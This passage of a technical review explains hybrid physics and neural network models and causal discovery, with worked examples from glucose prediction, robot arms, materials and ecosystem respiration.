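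When H and V are the only learned functions, multiplying the equation of motion by the velocities shows that the machine's energy changes only by the work the motors do. The 2019 network did not guarantee this, because it learned the gravitational force directly rather than as the slope of a potential. A force learned directly could create energy when the arm moves around a loop and returns to where it started. *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (2021) fixes this by using two networks for the kinetic and potential energy. *Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2020) lets kinetic energy depend on velocity in ways other than the quadratic formula above.

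In tests on a simulated two-joint robot and a real seven-joint arm, Lutter and colleagues' network learned while the robot was running and followed new trajectories better than other learned models. But an exact law still leaves some effects undetermined. If no motor acts on the machine, doubling both H and V leaves the motion unchanged but halves the predicted acceleration from a push. No number of recordings of a freely swinging arm can therefore determine how the arm will respond to its motors.

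### Scientific equations with learned parts

Engineers know the laws of a robot arm well, while physiologists have only approximate equations for most processes in the body. A hybrid model is useful there because the network can make up for what the equations miss. Zou, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response*, describe the range of such models with one set of equations:

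- ds/dt = c₁·m(s, x; β(t)) + c₂·f₁(s, x, c₃z; θ)
- dz/dt = f₂(x, z; θ)
- β(t) = β + c₄·f₃(x, z; θ)

Here s is the state of the body, x contains inputs such as food and insulin, and m is the scientific model with parameters β. The functions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are neural networks with weights θ, and z is an extra hidden state that the networks can use. Each of the four constants is a switch, set to 0 or 1:

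| Model | Switches set to 1 | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic model | c₁ | Nothing |
| Latent parameter model | c₁, c₄ | How the parameters change over time |
| Latent parameters with a correction | c₁, c₂, c₄ | The parameters and an added correction |
| Mechanistic neural ODE | c₂ | Every rate equation, with known dependencies kept |
| Black-box neural ODE | c₂ | Every rate equation, with no restrictions |

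The last two models have the same switches and differ only in their masks, which are tables of zeros and ones. A 1 in row i and column j of the state mask means that the rate of change of variable i may depend on variable j. A second mask shows which inputs each rate of change may depend on. Together, the masks contain the arrows of the scientific model's causal graph, so the mechanistic neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) keeps that graph without the scientific model's equations.

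Zou and colleagues first trained the equations and their parameters alone, then froze them and trained the correction on the remaining error. This keeps the correction from fitting what the equations could explain, but any errors in the equations after the first stage stay there.

### When the law is incomplete or wrong

The heated room shows how the options differ. Suppose the modeller again mistakenly takes k to be 120 W/K instead of 100, but also has the result of one experiment, in which an extra 500 W warmed the room by 5 K.

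| How the law enters | What it guarantees | Prediction for 500 W | Prediction for 1,000 W (truth: 10 K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | No exact property | 4.58 K, if the law and the measurement have equal weight | 8.33 K, from the law alone |
| Exact law with k fixed | Every prediction obeys the assumed law | 4.17 K | 8.33 K |
| Equation with a learned correction | None, unless the correction is restricted | 5 K | 9.17 K if the correction stays the same, otherwise anything |
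| Equation with k learned | Every prediction obeys the law for some k | 5 K | 10 K |

Learning k works best here because the law's form is right and the data come from an experiment. The thermostat's record alone would again leave k undetermined. The same problem affects the recovery of true parameter values in larger hybrid models.

Enforcing the law exactly gives the largest error on the measured case, but that error is easy to notice. Adding the correction makes the fit perfect, which hides the fact that k is wrong. The penalty gives an error between these two, and its prediction matches neither the measurement nor the law.

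An exact law can also hide an error if it leaves out a force. Suppose a motor slowly raises a hinged arm, and at some angle it must supply 10 N·m against gravity and 2 N·m against friction. A Lagrangian network with no friction term can fit these data perfectly by attributing all 12 N·m to gravity. When the motor slowly lowers the arm through the same angle, friction helps hold it up, so the motor needs to supply only 8 N·m, but the network still predicts 12. If the training data include movement in both directions, no potential can fit both values, and the residual error shows that something is missing from the model.

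The network's weights can also go out of date, for example when a robot picks up a load heavier than any in training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine this case in *Physics-Informed Causal Reasoning for Nonstationary Robot Dynamics*.

When a physical law is incomplete, a more flexible model usually predicts better, but the added flexibility can reverse effects that the original equations got right.

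### Predicting blood glucose after exercise

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must take it by injection or pump. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, and glucose can fall dangerously low. A model that could compare the effects of eating a snack and taking a smaller insulin dose would help people exercise safely.

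Zou and colleagues used data from 78 adults in a study of exercise at home. Each of the 143 recordings covered the four hours before the end of a workout and the 30 minutes after it. The models predicted glucose over the 30 minutes after the workout from the glucose history, insulin, carbohydrate intake, heart rate and step count. The mechanistic model was the UVA/Padova simulator, which has over 30 state variables. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts it as a substitute for pre-clinical trials of automated insulin systems.

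The hybrid models generally predicted better than either the simulator or the black-box networks. Zou and colleagues then gave each model the same history with three different futures and checked which one it predicted would have the highest average glucose. They drew the three futures from one of these sets:

- 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate at the end of exercise
- 0, 2.5 or 5 units of insulin over the next half hour
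- no change, 50 grams of carbohydrate, or 10 units of insulin
- the heart rates typical of aerobic, interval or resistance training

Most of the hybrid and black-box models had an error rate statistically indistinguishable from the 67% expected when choosing at random among three options. Errors generally increased from mechanistic to black-box models. In their conference slides, Zou and colleagues give the same warning about the black-box models, which predicted better than the simulator but ranked interventions worse.

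No participant tried the three alternatives, so the correct answers come from medical knowledge rather than measured outcomes. They can expose a gross error, such as a prediction that 100 grams of carbohydrate will lower glucose, but they can't show whether a model gets the size of an effect right.

### Why carbohydrate and insulin mislead the model

People usually take insulin when they are about to eat, so the planned meal is a confounder that leads to both the carbohydrate and the insulin. A model may wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose if glucose then rises, or that carbohydrate lowers it if the dose outweighs the meal and glucose falls. Zou and colleagues had already excluded pumps that adjust the dose automatically in response to the glucose sensor, so this confounding did not come from a controller like the thermostat.

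They reproduced the problem in a simulation with one equation:

dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂

Here y stands for glucose, x₁ for carbohydrate and x₂ for insulin. In the simulated record, x₂ is almost exactly 1.5 times x₁. Suppose a model has the right form, −y + a·x₁ + b·x₂, and only has to learn a and b. The record mainly determines a + 1.5b, which is −0.5, and many pairs of values satisfy that:

| Effect of carbohydrate (a) | Effect of insulin (b) | Combined effect in the record |
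|---|---|---|
| +1 (true) | −1 (true) | −0.5·x₁ |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5·x₁ |
| −2 | +1 | −0.5·x₁ |

In the last row, both effects have the wrong sign, yet the predictions are almost the same for every recorded meal. The slight random variation in x₂ could in principle distinguish the rows, but it contributes so little to the prediction error that the model can easily be trained without learning from it. Zou and colleagues found that even hybrid models containing the true equation needed extra information to get the signs right.

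The masks don't determine the sign of an effect because they encode only the causal graph's arrows. In the original simulator, the form of the equations determines the signs, but the mechanistic neural ODE discards that form. A modeller could require the network's response to always increase with carbohydrate, but Zou and colleagues reject this because it would limit the network's flexibility too much.

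### Rewarding the correct ranking

Doctors often cannot say exactly how much a snack will raise someone's glucose, but they know that a larger snack will raise it more. Zou and colleagues add this knowledge to the training loss:

L_hybrid = (1 − α)·L_pred + α·L_causal

L_pred is the average squared prediction error. To calculate L_causal, the model predicts the outcome of each alternative i and gives it a score uᵢ, in this case the average predicted glucose. If alternative * is known to have the highest score, then

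L_causal = −log[ exp(φu*) / Σᵢ exp(φuᵢ) ]

The fraction lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the model gives the correct alternative a much higher score than the others. The constant φ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. Using the fraction instead of a right-or-wrong result makes the loss smooth, which is necessary for adjusting the weights during training.

Suppose a model predicts average glucose of 150, 145 and 140 mg/dL after 0, 50 and 100 grams of carbohydrate, which is the wrong order. With φ = 0.1, the causal loss is 1.68. If the model instead predicts 140, 145 and 150, the loss drops to 0.68. Computing this loss doesn't require giving a patient these amounts of carbohydrate, because it compares the model's predictions only with each other.

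Zou and colleagues report the errors for values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0, most models ranked the interventions no better than chance. As α increased, the ranking error fell substantially in every hybrid and black-box model, and fastest in the hybrids. The hybrids' prediction error stayed stable over a wide range of α, while that of the black-box models varied more. At α = 1, which gives the measured glucose no weight, all the models predicted worse. With a suitable α, the hybrids had lower prediction and ranking errors than both the simulator and the black-box models. The simulator also misranked some interventions because it lacks some of the mechanisms involved in exercise.

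These main results partly test whether the models learned a rule they were taught in training, because the training and test interventions came from the same four sets. In a more convincing experiment, Zou and colleagues trained models on carbohydrate alone and insulin alone, then tested them on 45 grams of carbohydrate combined with 2.25, 3 or 4.5 units of insulin. At moderate values of α, most models still ranked these new combinations better than models trained only to predict.

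The method's main limit is that someone must know the ranking beforehand. It can stop a model from contradicting established knowledge, but it cannot discover which of two untested treatments works better. It also depends on that knowledge being correct. When Zou and colleagues corrupted 5%, 10% or 20% of the rankings used to train the mechanistic neural ODE, the model made more errors as the corruption increased. It still did better than with no ranking loss, but at high corruption a large α made the ranking worse than a moderate α did.

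Knowing the ranking also does not determine the size of an effect. In the snack example, predictions of 130, 145 and 160 mg/dL give a causal loss of 0.24, compared with 0.68 for predictions of 140, 145 and 150. The causal loss therefore keeps falling as the differences grow, even after the order is right, and only the prediction error limits them. That limit may be weak when carbohydrate and insulin nearly always occur together.

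### Later work on glucose models

The size of the effect matters when a model chooses a dose, since too much insulin is as dangerous as too little. In *From Prediction to Practice*, Namazi and Shakeri (2026) tested this with the UVA/Padova simulator and a simulated version of Control-IQ, a commercial system that adjusts insulin automatically. They trained forecasting models on data from ordinary operation, then simulated pairs of episodes with the same patient, history and meals but different insulin doses.

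Several models predicted the wrong direction of change in more than 90% of cases when the pump's continuous background insulin changed. The cause is similar to the one in the thermostat example. The controller delivers more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a model can learn that more insulin goes with higher glucose. Another model, DLinear, predicted no effect because it forecasts each variable only from that variable's own past.

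Some models did better on boluses, the larger single doses that people take with meals or to correct high glucose, and usually predicted the direction of their effect correctly. But these models still often chose doses that led to a higher risk in the simulator, so predicting the right direction was not enough to make a model safe for choosing doses. The comparison did not include a model trained with a ranking loss. That loss might well have corrected the direction of the background insulin effect, but it would not by itself have given the effect the right size.

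In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, Esponera and Cinà (2025) use a simulator to teach a network the size of effects as well as their direction. Their network has 13 modules, one for each variable in an older version of the UVA/Padova simulator. During training, they insert the value of one variable from one simulated patient into the simulator's calculation for another patient. They make the same replacement in the corresponding module of the network and penalise any difference between the network's result and the simulator's. This method, called interchange intervention training, trains the network on interventions inside the mechanism as well as on its final output.

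The network trained this way predicted glucose after breakfast better than the same network with ordinary training, at every interval from 30 minutes to two hours, but all the patients were simulated. Esponera and Cinà also had to remove some feedback terms from the simulator, because their network made each prediction in one step and could not represent loops. They warn that the method will align a network with a causal model even if that model is wrong. The method therefore requires much more prior knowledge than a ranking does and copies more of the errors in that knowledge.

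Physiological models can also be too large for the available data. In *Automatic and Structure-Aware Sparsification of Hybrid Neural ODEs*, Zou and Tian (2025) note that a leading glucose model has more than 20 unmeasured states but fewer than five measured ones. When neural networks replace the equations, the surplus states make overfitting more likely. Their method merges each feedback loop into a single node, adds shortcuts along the known pathways, and applies a penalty that removes unnecessary connections. In their experiments, the smaller models predicted better than both the full models and common black-box models.

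When simplifying the graph merges two variables into one node, the model can no longer represent an intervention that holds one of them fixed while the other responds. The penalty also selects arrows by how much they improve prediction, and predictive accuracy cannot distinguish the effects of two inputs that always occur together. However, Zou and Tian's default settings prevent an input from acting directly on glucose where the physiological model contains only an indirect path.

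Records from real patients show the same difficulty. *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026) presents a glucose model that can simulate changes to planned meals, insulin and exercise. When the simulation added insulin, predicted glucose first rose and then fell, dropping further at higher doses. The paper warns against reading this response as causal, because people took a correction dose on its own in only about a third of cases. Its simulation of a 40-gram meal was more plausible, as glucose rose less when the insulin came before the meal.

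*Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) goes further and uses its predictions to recommend doses. It tests these doses on ten simulated adults, including cases where the background insulin is 10% too high or 20% too low. It also runs the method on glucose recorded from real patients in a clinical trial and compares the recommended doses with those clinicians suggested at the time. This comparison can identify recommendations that differ sharply from medical practice, but it can't show what the patients' glucose would have been after the recommended doses.

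## Learning the causal graph when part of the physics is known

The causal arrows in the glucose models came from physiology. In many other systems, scientists know only some of the arrows and have to infer the rest from data, which is called causal discovery. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* notes that causal discovery has become a mature field in climate science over the past decade, while materials and condensed-matter physicists, whose theories normally supply the arrows, have hardly used it.

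### Equivalent graphs

Many discovery algorithms work from independence, which means that knowing one variable gives no information about another. Suppose a household records the outdoor temperature, its gas use and its gas bill, and the price of gas fluctuates. Cold weather raises gas use, which raises the bill. The outdoor temperature and the bill are therefore correlated, but among days with the same gas use they are independent. Three graphs imply exactly this pattern:

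- outdoor temperature → gas use → bill
- outdoor temperature ← gas use ← bill
- outdoor temperature ← gas use → bill

These graphs are called equivalent, and more records of the same kind cannot distinguish them. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) describes this as a fundamental limitation of methods based on independence.

If the household also records the price, the data can determine the direction of some arrows. Price and gas use are independent as long as the household ignores the price, but among days with the same bill, a high price implies low gas use. Only a graph with arrows from both variables into the bill, called a v-structure, gives this pattern. The arrow between the outdoor temperature and gas use can still point either way.

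These inferences depend on three assumptions, which Kennaway sets out:

- **Acyclicity.** Following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself.
- **The Markov condition.** Once a variable's direct causes are known, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect. This fails if the graph omits a common cause.
- **Faithfulness.** Variables are independent only where the Markov condition requires it.

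### How physical systems break the assumptions

Feedback breaks acyclicity. Dividing time into steps, as Sokol and Hansen do, removes the loops if the measurements are faster than the feedback.

Faithfulness fails when the effects along two paths cancel. In an example from *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023), X affects Z directly with strength c and through Y with strength ab. If ab + c = 0, X and Z are uncorrelated. The paper calls such cases very rare, which is reasonable when the strengths are unrelated, but a controller such as the thermostat is designed to produce this cancellation.

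An influence can also be invisible without any cancellation. In Kennaway's example, a varying voltage across a capacitor drives a current proportional to the voltage's rate of change. Over a long record, the correlation between voltage and current is zero. If the voltage varies at random and the samples are too far apart, every other measure of dependence goes to zero as well. Two causes may also matter only in combination, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists as a violation of faithfulness. If two switches control a hallway light and people leave each one up or down at random, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help predict whether the light is on.

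Exact physical laws can also make the PC algorithm, a standard discovery method, remove real causal links. PC removes the link between two variables if they are independent given some other variable. Suppose an electric current determines a heater's power by an exact formula, and the power warms a room. Once the current is known, the power adds no information about the room's temperature, so PC removes the link between power and temperature. Once the power is known, the current adds no information either, so PC also removes the link between current and temperature. The learned graph then shows no effect of the heater on the room. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) uses an abstract version of this example to show that PC is unreliable when one variable is an exact function of another.

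Nearly exact relations are common in physical data. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) says they are likely between neighbouring points on a climate grid. Some algorithms can detect these relations, but *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) notes that the earlier algorithms it reviews recover the graph only up to an equivalence class.

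### Ruling out arrows and adding prior strengths

The simplest way to use physics is to forbid an arrow. In the gas example, household gas use does not change the weather. Forbidding arrows into the outdoor temperature eliminates two of the three equivalent graphs and leaves the correct one, even without the price data.

Physics can also constrain the effects themselves. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) lets a scientist specify the qualitative effect of an intervention, such as that insulin lowers glucose. This restricts the possible paths from insulin to glucose and the strengths along them. The method uses the same kind of knowledge as the ranking loss for glucose models, but applies it to learning the graph.

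*Physics-Informed Causal MDPs for Sequential Constraint Repair in Engineering Simulation Pipelines* (Qiao, 2026) rules out some arrows in the causal graph and sets prior estimates of causal strength. It aims to repair engineering simulations in which one fault can cause others. The stages are ordered as units, physics, numerics, solver and execution, and a fault can cause others only in its own stage or a later one. Solutions of physical equations, such as the heat equation, give a first estimate of how strongly one fault affects another, and the data then refine it.

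With 300 training episodes, Qiao's method repaired 76.2% of the simulations, compared with 70.8% for the best alternative. With about ten times as much data, the lead shrank to 2.8 percentage points, as expected, since a prior matters most when data are scarce. But simply repairing faults in the order of the dependency graph succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random order, so most of the benefit came from knowing the order. The test measured successful repairs, not whether the estimated strengths were correct.

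### Reading unknown influences from the noise

Chen and colleagues start from known rate equations for some of the variables and look for causal influences in what those equations leave unexplained. Their model is a stochastic differential equation:

dxᵢ = gᵢ(x, t) dt + hᵢ(causes of xᵢ) dWᵢ

The drift, gᵢ, is the known rate of change. Wᵢ is Brownian motion, independent for each variable, and hᵢ sets the size of the random fluctuations. The method defines the unknown causes of xᵢ as the variables that hᵢ depends on. In the main version, hᵢ is a weighted sum of the variables, and each variable with a nonzero weight has an arrow to xᵢ in the graph. The graph can contain loops.

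The estimation has three steps:

1. Subtract the change that the known equations predict over a time step Δt. This leaves the residual r = (xᵢ(t + Δt) − xᵢ(t) − gᵢΔt)/√Δt.
2. For candidate weights θ, calculate the variance that the residual should have at each step, v = (θ·x)².
3. Choose the weights that minimise the average of ½[log(v + c) + r²/(v + c)], plus a penalty λ·Σ|θⱼ|.

For example, suppose the noise in x₁ has size 0.5·x₂. When x₂ is 4, the residuals average zero and their squares average 4. Ignoring c and the penalty, the average loss is 1.19 for the correct variance of 4, compared with 2 for a variance of 1 and 1.51 for a variance of 16. An ordinary regression of the residuals on x₂ would miss this effect, because x₂ changes their size but not their average. The method can find the arrows into a variable but not the overall sign of their weights, because the loss depends only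 on the square of θ·x and stays the same when every weight changes sign.

The penalty sets weak weights to exactly zero. The constant c prevents division by zero when a variable has no causes, but a value that is too large hides real influences. In a test with five variables and 500 time steps, the estimated graph had 3.4 wrong edges on average with c at 0.3 and 7.2 with c at 0.8.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method adds no false arrows and, if every true weight is large enough, misses no true ones. With p variables and at most s causes for each, the data required grows in proportion to s³·log p. Doubling the number of causes multiplies the requirement by eight, while squaring the number of variables only doubles it. The proof assumes that the drift is linear, or close to linear over the range of the data, and that few variables affect each one. It also assumes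 that a variable's causes are not too strongly correlated with the other variables, a condition that control and seasonal weather often violate. Every variable in the graph must be measured, so the method does not apply directly to causes hidden in images.

### What happens when the known physics is wrong

An error of δ in the drift changes the residual r by δ√Δt, while the size of the noise in r does not depend on the time step. With a time step of 0.01, for example, an error of 1 changes r by only 0.1. Chen and colleagues' theorem therefore allows larger errors in the physics when the time steps are shorter.

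They tested this on a five-variable system with known equations for two variables. With the correct equations, the method found 90% of the true arrows. When they perturbed all four coefficients of those equations, it found 84%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. The share of reported arrows that were false stayed at 2.5%. This is encouraging for users whose physics is imperfect, but it also suggests that the correct equations contributed little in this test.

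Known physical terms contribute more when the system changes quickly. For example, the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic model of convection, include the term 10(y − x), which gives the rate of change of x. When y exceeds x by 5, this rate is 50, so omitting the term would shift the residual by 5 over a time step of 0.1.

Chen and colleagues used the Lorenz equations and the Lotka–Volterra predator–prey equations. They added two variables to each system, and these could change the size of the noise in the original variables. They gave the method the original equations but not the rate equations of the added variables. The table gives the average number of edges that were missing, extra or reversed.

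| System | Unknown graph | Form of influence | Chen and colleagues | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra | Without loops | Linear | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Lotka–Volterra | Without loops | Nonlinear | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| Lotka–Volterra | With loops | Linear | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Lotka–Volterra | With loops | Nonlinear | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Lorenz | Without loops | Linear | 1.2 | 7.9 |
| Lorenz | Without loops | Nonlinear | 1.5 | 6.7 |
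| Lorenz | With loops | Linear | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| Lorenz | With loops | Nonlinear | 3.1 | 6.5 |

The comparison favours the new method because the simulations put every unknown influence in the noise and most of the other methods look for influences elsewhere. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call the other methods reference points. The results show that the method works when its model is right, but they don't show that it is the best choice for an unfamiliar system.

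Their test on real data used a year of COVID-19 case counts from an American state. They divided the population into susceptible, infected and removed people and fitted the standard epidemic equations. Using their method, they found that the susceptible and infected groups each affected the noise in both, while the removed group had no influence. This matches the pattern they derived from the epidemic literature, but nobody knows the true graph.

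That reference pattern also conflicts with a conservation law. It gives the susceptible and infected groups independent noise and the removed group none, so the total population would fluctuate at random. In the data, the three groups always add up to the same total because Chen and colleagues calculated them that way. In a real epidemic, each infection moves one person from the susceptible group to the infected group, so fluctuations in the two groups are linked.

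### Is changing the noise a kind of causing?

Suppose a variable x₁ follows the equation dx₁ = −x₁ dt + 0.5·x₂ dW. Under Sokol and Hansen's definition of an intervention, holding x₂ at 2 makes x₁ fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of 0.71. Holding x₂ at 4 doubles the standard deviation to 1.41 but leaves the average at zero.

So x₂ has a causal effect on x₁, which matters to anyone worried about extreme values of x₁. But most people who ask what causes x₁ want to know how to raise or lower it, and x₂ is no use for that. In a nonlinear system, more noise can also shift the average of x₁, but you can't tell from the arrow alone whether it will or in which direction.

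The definition also fits poorly with one of Chen and colleagues' examples, in which hunting reduces a predator population. Hunting lowers the population's average growth rate, so it belongs in the drift. If the known equations omit hunting, the method treats the omission as an error in the physics. Such errors have little effect on the result at short time steps, so the method is likely to miss mechanisms that the equations leave out.

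Chen and colleagues describe their definition as a complement to other notions of causality. It suits systems whose average behaviour is well understood but whose variability is not. In such a system, an arrow from xⱼ to xᵢ means that xⱼ changes how unpredictable xᵢ is.

### A guarantee for systems with delays

Boussard, Debouchage and Saulus (2026), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Drivers and Dynamics of Delayed Physical Systems*, look for causes in the drift instead and keep the size of the noise constant. Their systems can also respond to past states, as the climate does:

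dX = G(X(t), X(t − τ₁), …, X(t − τ_q)) dt + Σ dW

An arrow with a given delay runs from one variable to another if the second variable's average rate of change depends on the first variable's value that long ago. This definition is much closer to the usual meaning of a cause. The method needs no known equations. A neural network learns G, and training minimises the squared error in the predicted rates plus λ times the number of arrows.

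With unlimited data, this recovers the correct graph and the correct G if λ is positive and less than

(length of the usable record) × s² / d

Here s is the smallest error from leaving out a true cause, and d is the largest number of causes of any one variable. For a record of length 100, with s = 0.3 and d = 3, λ must be below 3. A false arrow then adds a penalty of λ without improving the fit, while removing true arrows worsens the fit by more than it reduces the penalty.

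The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The delays are known, and the data include every variable in the system.
- Random noise acts on every variable, so no exact law ties them together and the system can reach any state.
- Each true cause has a measurable effect on the rate of change.
- The network can represent the true G, and training finds the best possible solution.

Boussard and colleagues call a version of the third assumption "faithfulness". Their version is weaker than ordinary faithfulness, because two paths can cancel in the correlations while each still affects a rate of change. The heated room violates the first two assumptions, since the sun is unmeasured and the thermostat responds exactly.

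A further assumption for a finite record is that the system's damping outweighs the destabilising effect of its past states. Even then, more samples alone are not enough, because the result also depends on the length of the record, the spacing of the samples and the flexibility of the network.

The method had the best average rank on CausalDynamics, a benchmark of more than 14,000 simulated systems, but its scores were modest. One measure was the probability of ranking a true arrow above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The method scored 0.64 on simple chaotic systems and 0.60 on coupled systems with delays, while the closest alternative, which has no guarantee, scored 0.64 and 0.59. On a simulation of El Niño the new method scored 0.58, though it reached 0.86 on a simplified model of the ocean and atmosphere. These scores are far from the exact recovery in the theorem, partly because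 training uses an approximate penalty and many of the benchmark systems break the theorem's assumptions.

On Dysts, a collection of chaotic systems, the method made about half as many graph errors as an ordinary neural differential equation. It also predicted accurately for somewhat longer, but that difference was not statistically significant. Boussard and colleagues acknowledge that both benchmarks consist mostly of systems without delays, so the new part of the theory has had little testing.

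### Steering a robot to informative states

An experimenter can choose which states a system visits, while a passive record contains only those it happened to visit. Much of the theory of causal experiments assumes that the experimenter can set any variable directly. But a robot can only send commands to its motors, so it has to use them to reach the state the experiment requires. Engineers call a system controllable if its inputs can bring it to any chosen state.

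Baumann, Solowjow and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Causal Structure in Dynamical Systems*, use controllability to design experiments. To find out whether xⱼ affects xᵢ, the robot does the following:

1. It moves around and fits a rough model to the data, which will usually contain false links.
2. It uses the model to plan two experiments with the same commands and the same starting state, except for the value of xⱼ. It looks for a pair in which the model predicts a large difference in xᵢ.
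3. It steers itself to each starting state, runs the experiments and repeats them.
4. It measures the difference between the two sets of xᵢ trajectories with a statistic that is zero only if their distributions are the same.
5. It removes the link if the difference is no larger than a model without xⱼ would explain.

The planning matters because an influence can disappear in some states. If x₁(t + 1) = x₁(t)·x₂(t) and x₁ starts at 0, it stays at 0 whatever x₂ is. Starting x₁ at 1 reveals the influence. Baumann and colleagues prove that, with unlimited repetitions, the test gives the right answer if the robot can reach every state exactly and the rough model predicts smaller differences where an influence disappears. They extend the result to robots that can reach states only approximately. In linear systems with Gaussian noise, influences do not disappear in this way, so the second step needs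 no optimisation.

The method was tested on four joints of a real robot arm. The rough model linked every joint to every other joint and to every command. After the experiments, only the correct links remained, those from each command to its own joint. The model was then refitted to the same training data using only these links. In a test where the third joint started near its maximum angle, outside the training data, the refitted model predicted the first joint's movement closely, while the rough model was far off.

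This is a promising early result, but the task was easy in one respect because the correct graph had no links between different joints. A method that removed all such links without testing them would have done equally well. The arm also had built-in controllers that made each joint follow its commanded speed. In an uncontrolled arm, moving one joint exerts forces on the others, as the Coriolis and centrifugal terms show. The controllers counteract those forces, so the graph describes the arm together with its controllers.

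### Fixed physics and designed experiments together

*Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems* (Kraus, 2026) combines designed experiments with known physics to study how temperature and moisture change a material's stiffness, damage and other properties. The method fixes the balance of forces and the material's basic equations, and the algorithm has to identify which of 13 possible influences exist. Eight of them do. The algorithm calculates the stresses that each candidate graph implies for the measured deformation and checks whether the forces balance, so it does not need measurements of stress or damage inside the material.

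Physics has already settled the direction of every arrow from temperature and moisture, yet passive data can still give the wrong graph. Suppose stiffness is proportional to exp(a·T + b·w), where T and w are temperature and moisture relative to normal, and warm weather is always dry, so that w = −T. The data then determine only a − b. With Kraus's true values, a = −0.5 and b = −0.3, that difference is −0.2:

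| Effect of temperature (a) | Effect of moisture (b) | Fit to the warm, dry record | Stiffness when T = 1 and w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (true) | −0.3 (true) | Perfect | 45% of normal |
| −0.2 | 0 | Perfect | 82% of normal |
| 0 | +0.2 | Perfect | 122% of normal |

An algorithm that favors graphs with fewer arrows will select one of the wrong rows, because each of those has one arrow and the true graph has two. Varying temperature and moisture independently in a climate chamber solves the problem.

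Kraus compared the two kinds of data in simulations of a plate with a hole in it. The algorithm never recovered the correct graph when temperature and moisture had a correlation of −0.998, but it did in 7 of 10 runs with climate-chamber data. The models learned from passive data had an error of 3.6% in a climate within their training range, but in a hot and humid climate their error averaged 16.9% and reached 41.5%. The models learned from chamber data had errors of at most 3.2%.

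The same calculations can help choose the experiments. Kraus measures how sharply the force-balance score changes when each possible influence changes, and selects the tests that make the influences easiest to distinguish. This procedure picked sets of tests that ranked second or third out of 126, without using the true parameters. Kraus considers its main limitation to be that it does not detect the bias that measurement noise adds to the score. Real equipment is likely to be harder than the simulated plate, since discovery algorithms have performed poorly even on laboratory devices built with a known causal structure.

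## Estimating a physical parameter alongside a neural network

Scientists often know the causal graph and the form of a law that contains an unknown physical parameter and an unknown function. They commonly use a neural network for the function and fit the parameter at the same time. The parameter is often what they want most, because they can use it in other places and climates. Whether training can find it depends on which inputs the network receives.

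Ecosystem respiration, the carbon dioxide that all the organisms in a place release, is a good example. A standard model is

R = Rb · Q10^((T − Tref)/10)

where T is the air temperature and Tref is a reference temperature, here 15 °C. Rb is the base respiration, which varies with the season and with moisture. Q10 is the factor by which respiration increases when the temperature rises by 10 °C and the base respiration stays the same, so a Q10 of 1.5 means 50% more respiration.

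No one has a reliable formula for Rb, so a hybrid model uses a network for it. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, show what happens if temperature is one of the network's inputs. For any positive number c,

R = [Rb · c^((T − Tref)/10)] · [Q10/c]^((T − Tref)/10)

because the powers of c cancel. The first bracket is a function of temperature and the other inputs, so a flexible network can learn it as easily as it can learn Rb. With c = 0.75, a true Q10 of 1.5 becomes 2.0. Suppose the true base respiration is always 2 units:

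| Temperature (°C) | Respiration | Base respiration if Q10 = 1.5 | Base respiration if Q10 = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 15 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Both values of Q10 reproduce the respiration exactly. This problem is called equifinality, and more data would not remove it. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) calls a parameter structurally non-identifiable if even noise-free data cannot determine it, and practically non-identifiable if the available data cannot. Q10 is structurally non-identifiable here, whereas the separate effects of carbohydrate and insulin in Zou and colleagues' simulation were only practically non-identifiable.

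The two fits make the same predictions between 5 and 25 °C, but they can differ outside that range. If the network's output stays at its 25 °C value on a 35 °C day, the model with a Q10 of 2.0 predicts 6 units of respiration, but the true value is 4.5. The error also matters if someone uses the fitted Q10 in a climate model that has its own base respiration, because 10 °C of warming would then double respiration instead of increasing it by half.

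### Why agreement between training runs can mislead

One common check is to train a model several times from different random starting weights. Similar parameter estimates across runs do not necessarily mean that the data determine the parameter.

*Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026) reports a counterexample in a hybrid model of the water and carbon cycles. The model's training data include the total water that land loses to the air, but not how much of it passes through plants and how much evaporates from soil and wet leaves. Ten models with different random starts gave nearly the same value for the plants' share, with a spread of 0.031.

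Gikalo and colleagues then trained ten models together with an extra loss that pushed each model's average plant water loss away from its nearest neighbours' values. At every step, they removed the part of the push that would, to a first approximation, change the fit to the observations, and limited the size of the rest. The spread rose to 0.491, yet every model fitted the test data better than the worst ordinary model. The earlier agreement therefore came mostly from the training procedure. They consider even 0.491 a lower bound, because the push acts only between neighbours. They tested only one model and one unobserved quantity, but the method could be applied to others, including Q10.

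An ensemble also covers only the model structures its builders included. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* points out that models with the same wrong structure can give the same wrong answer.

### Double machine learning

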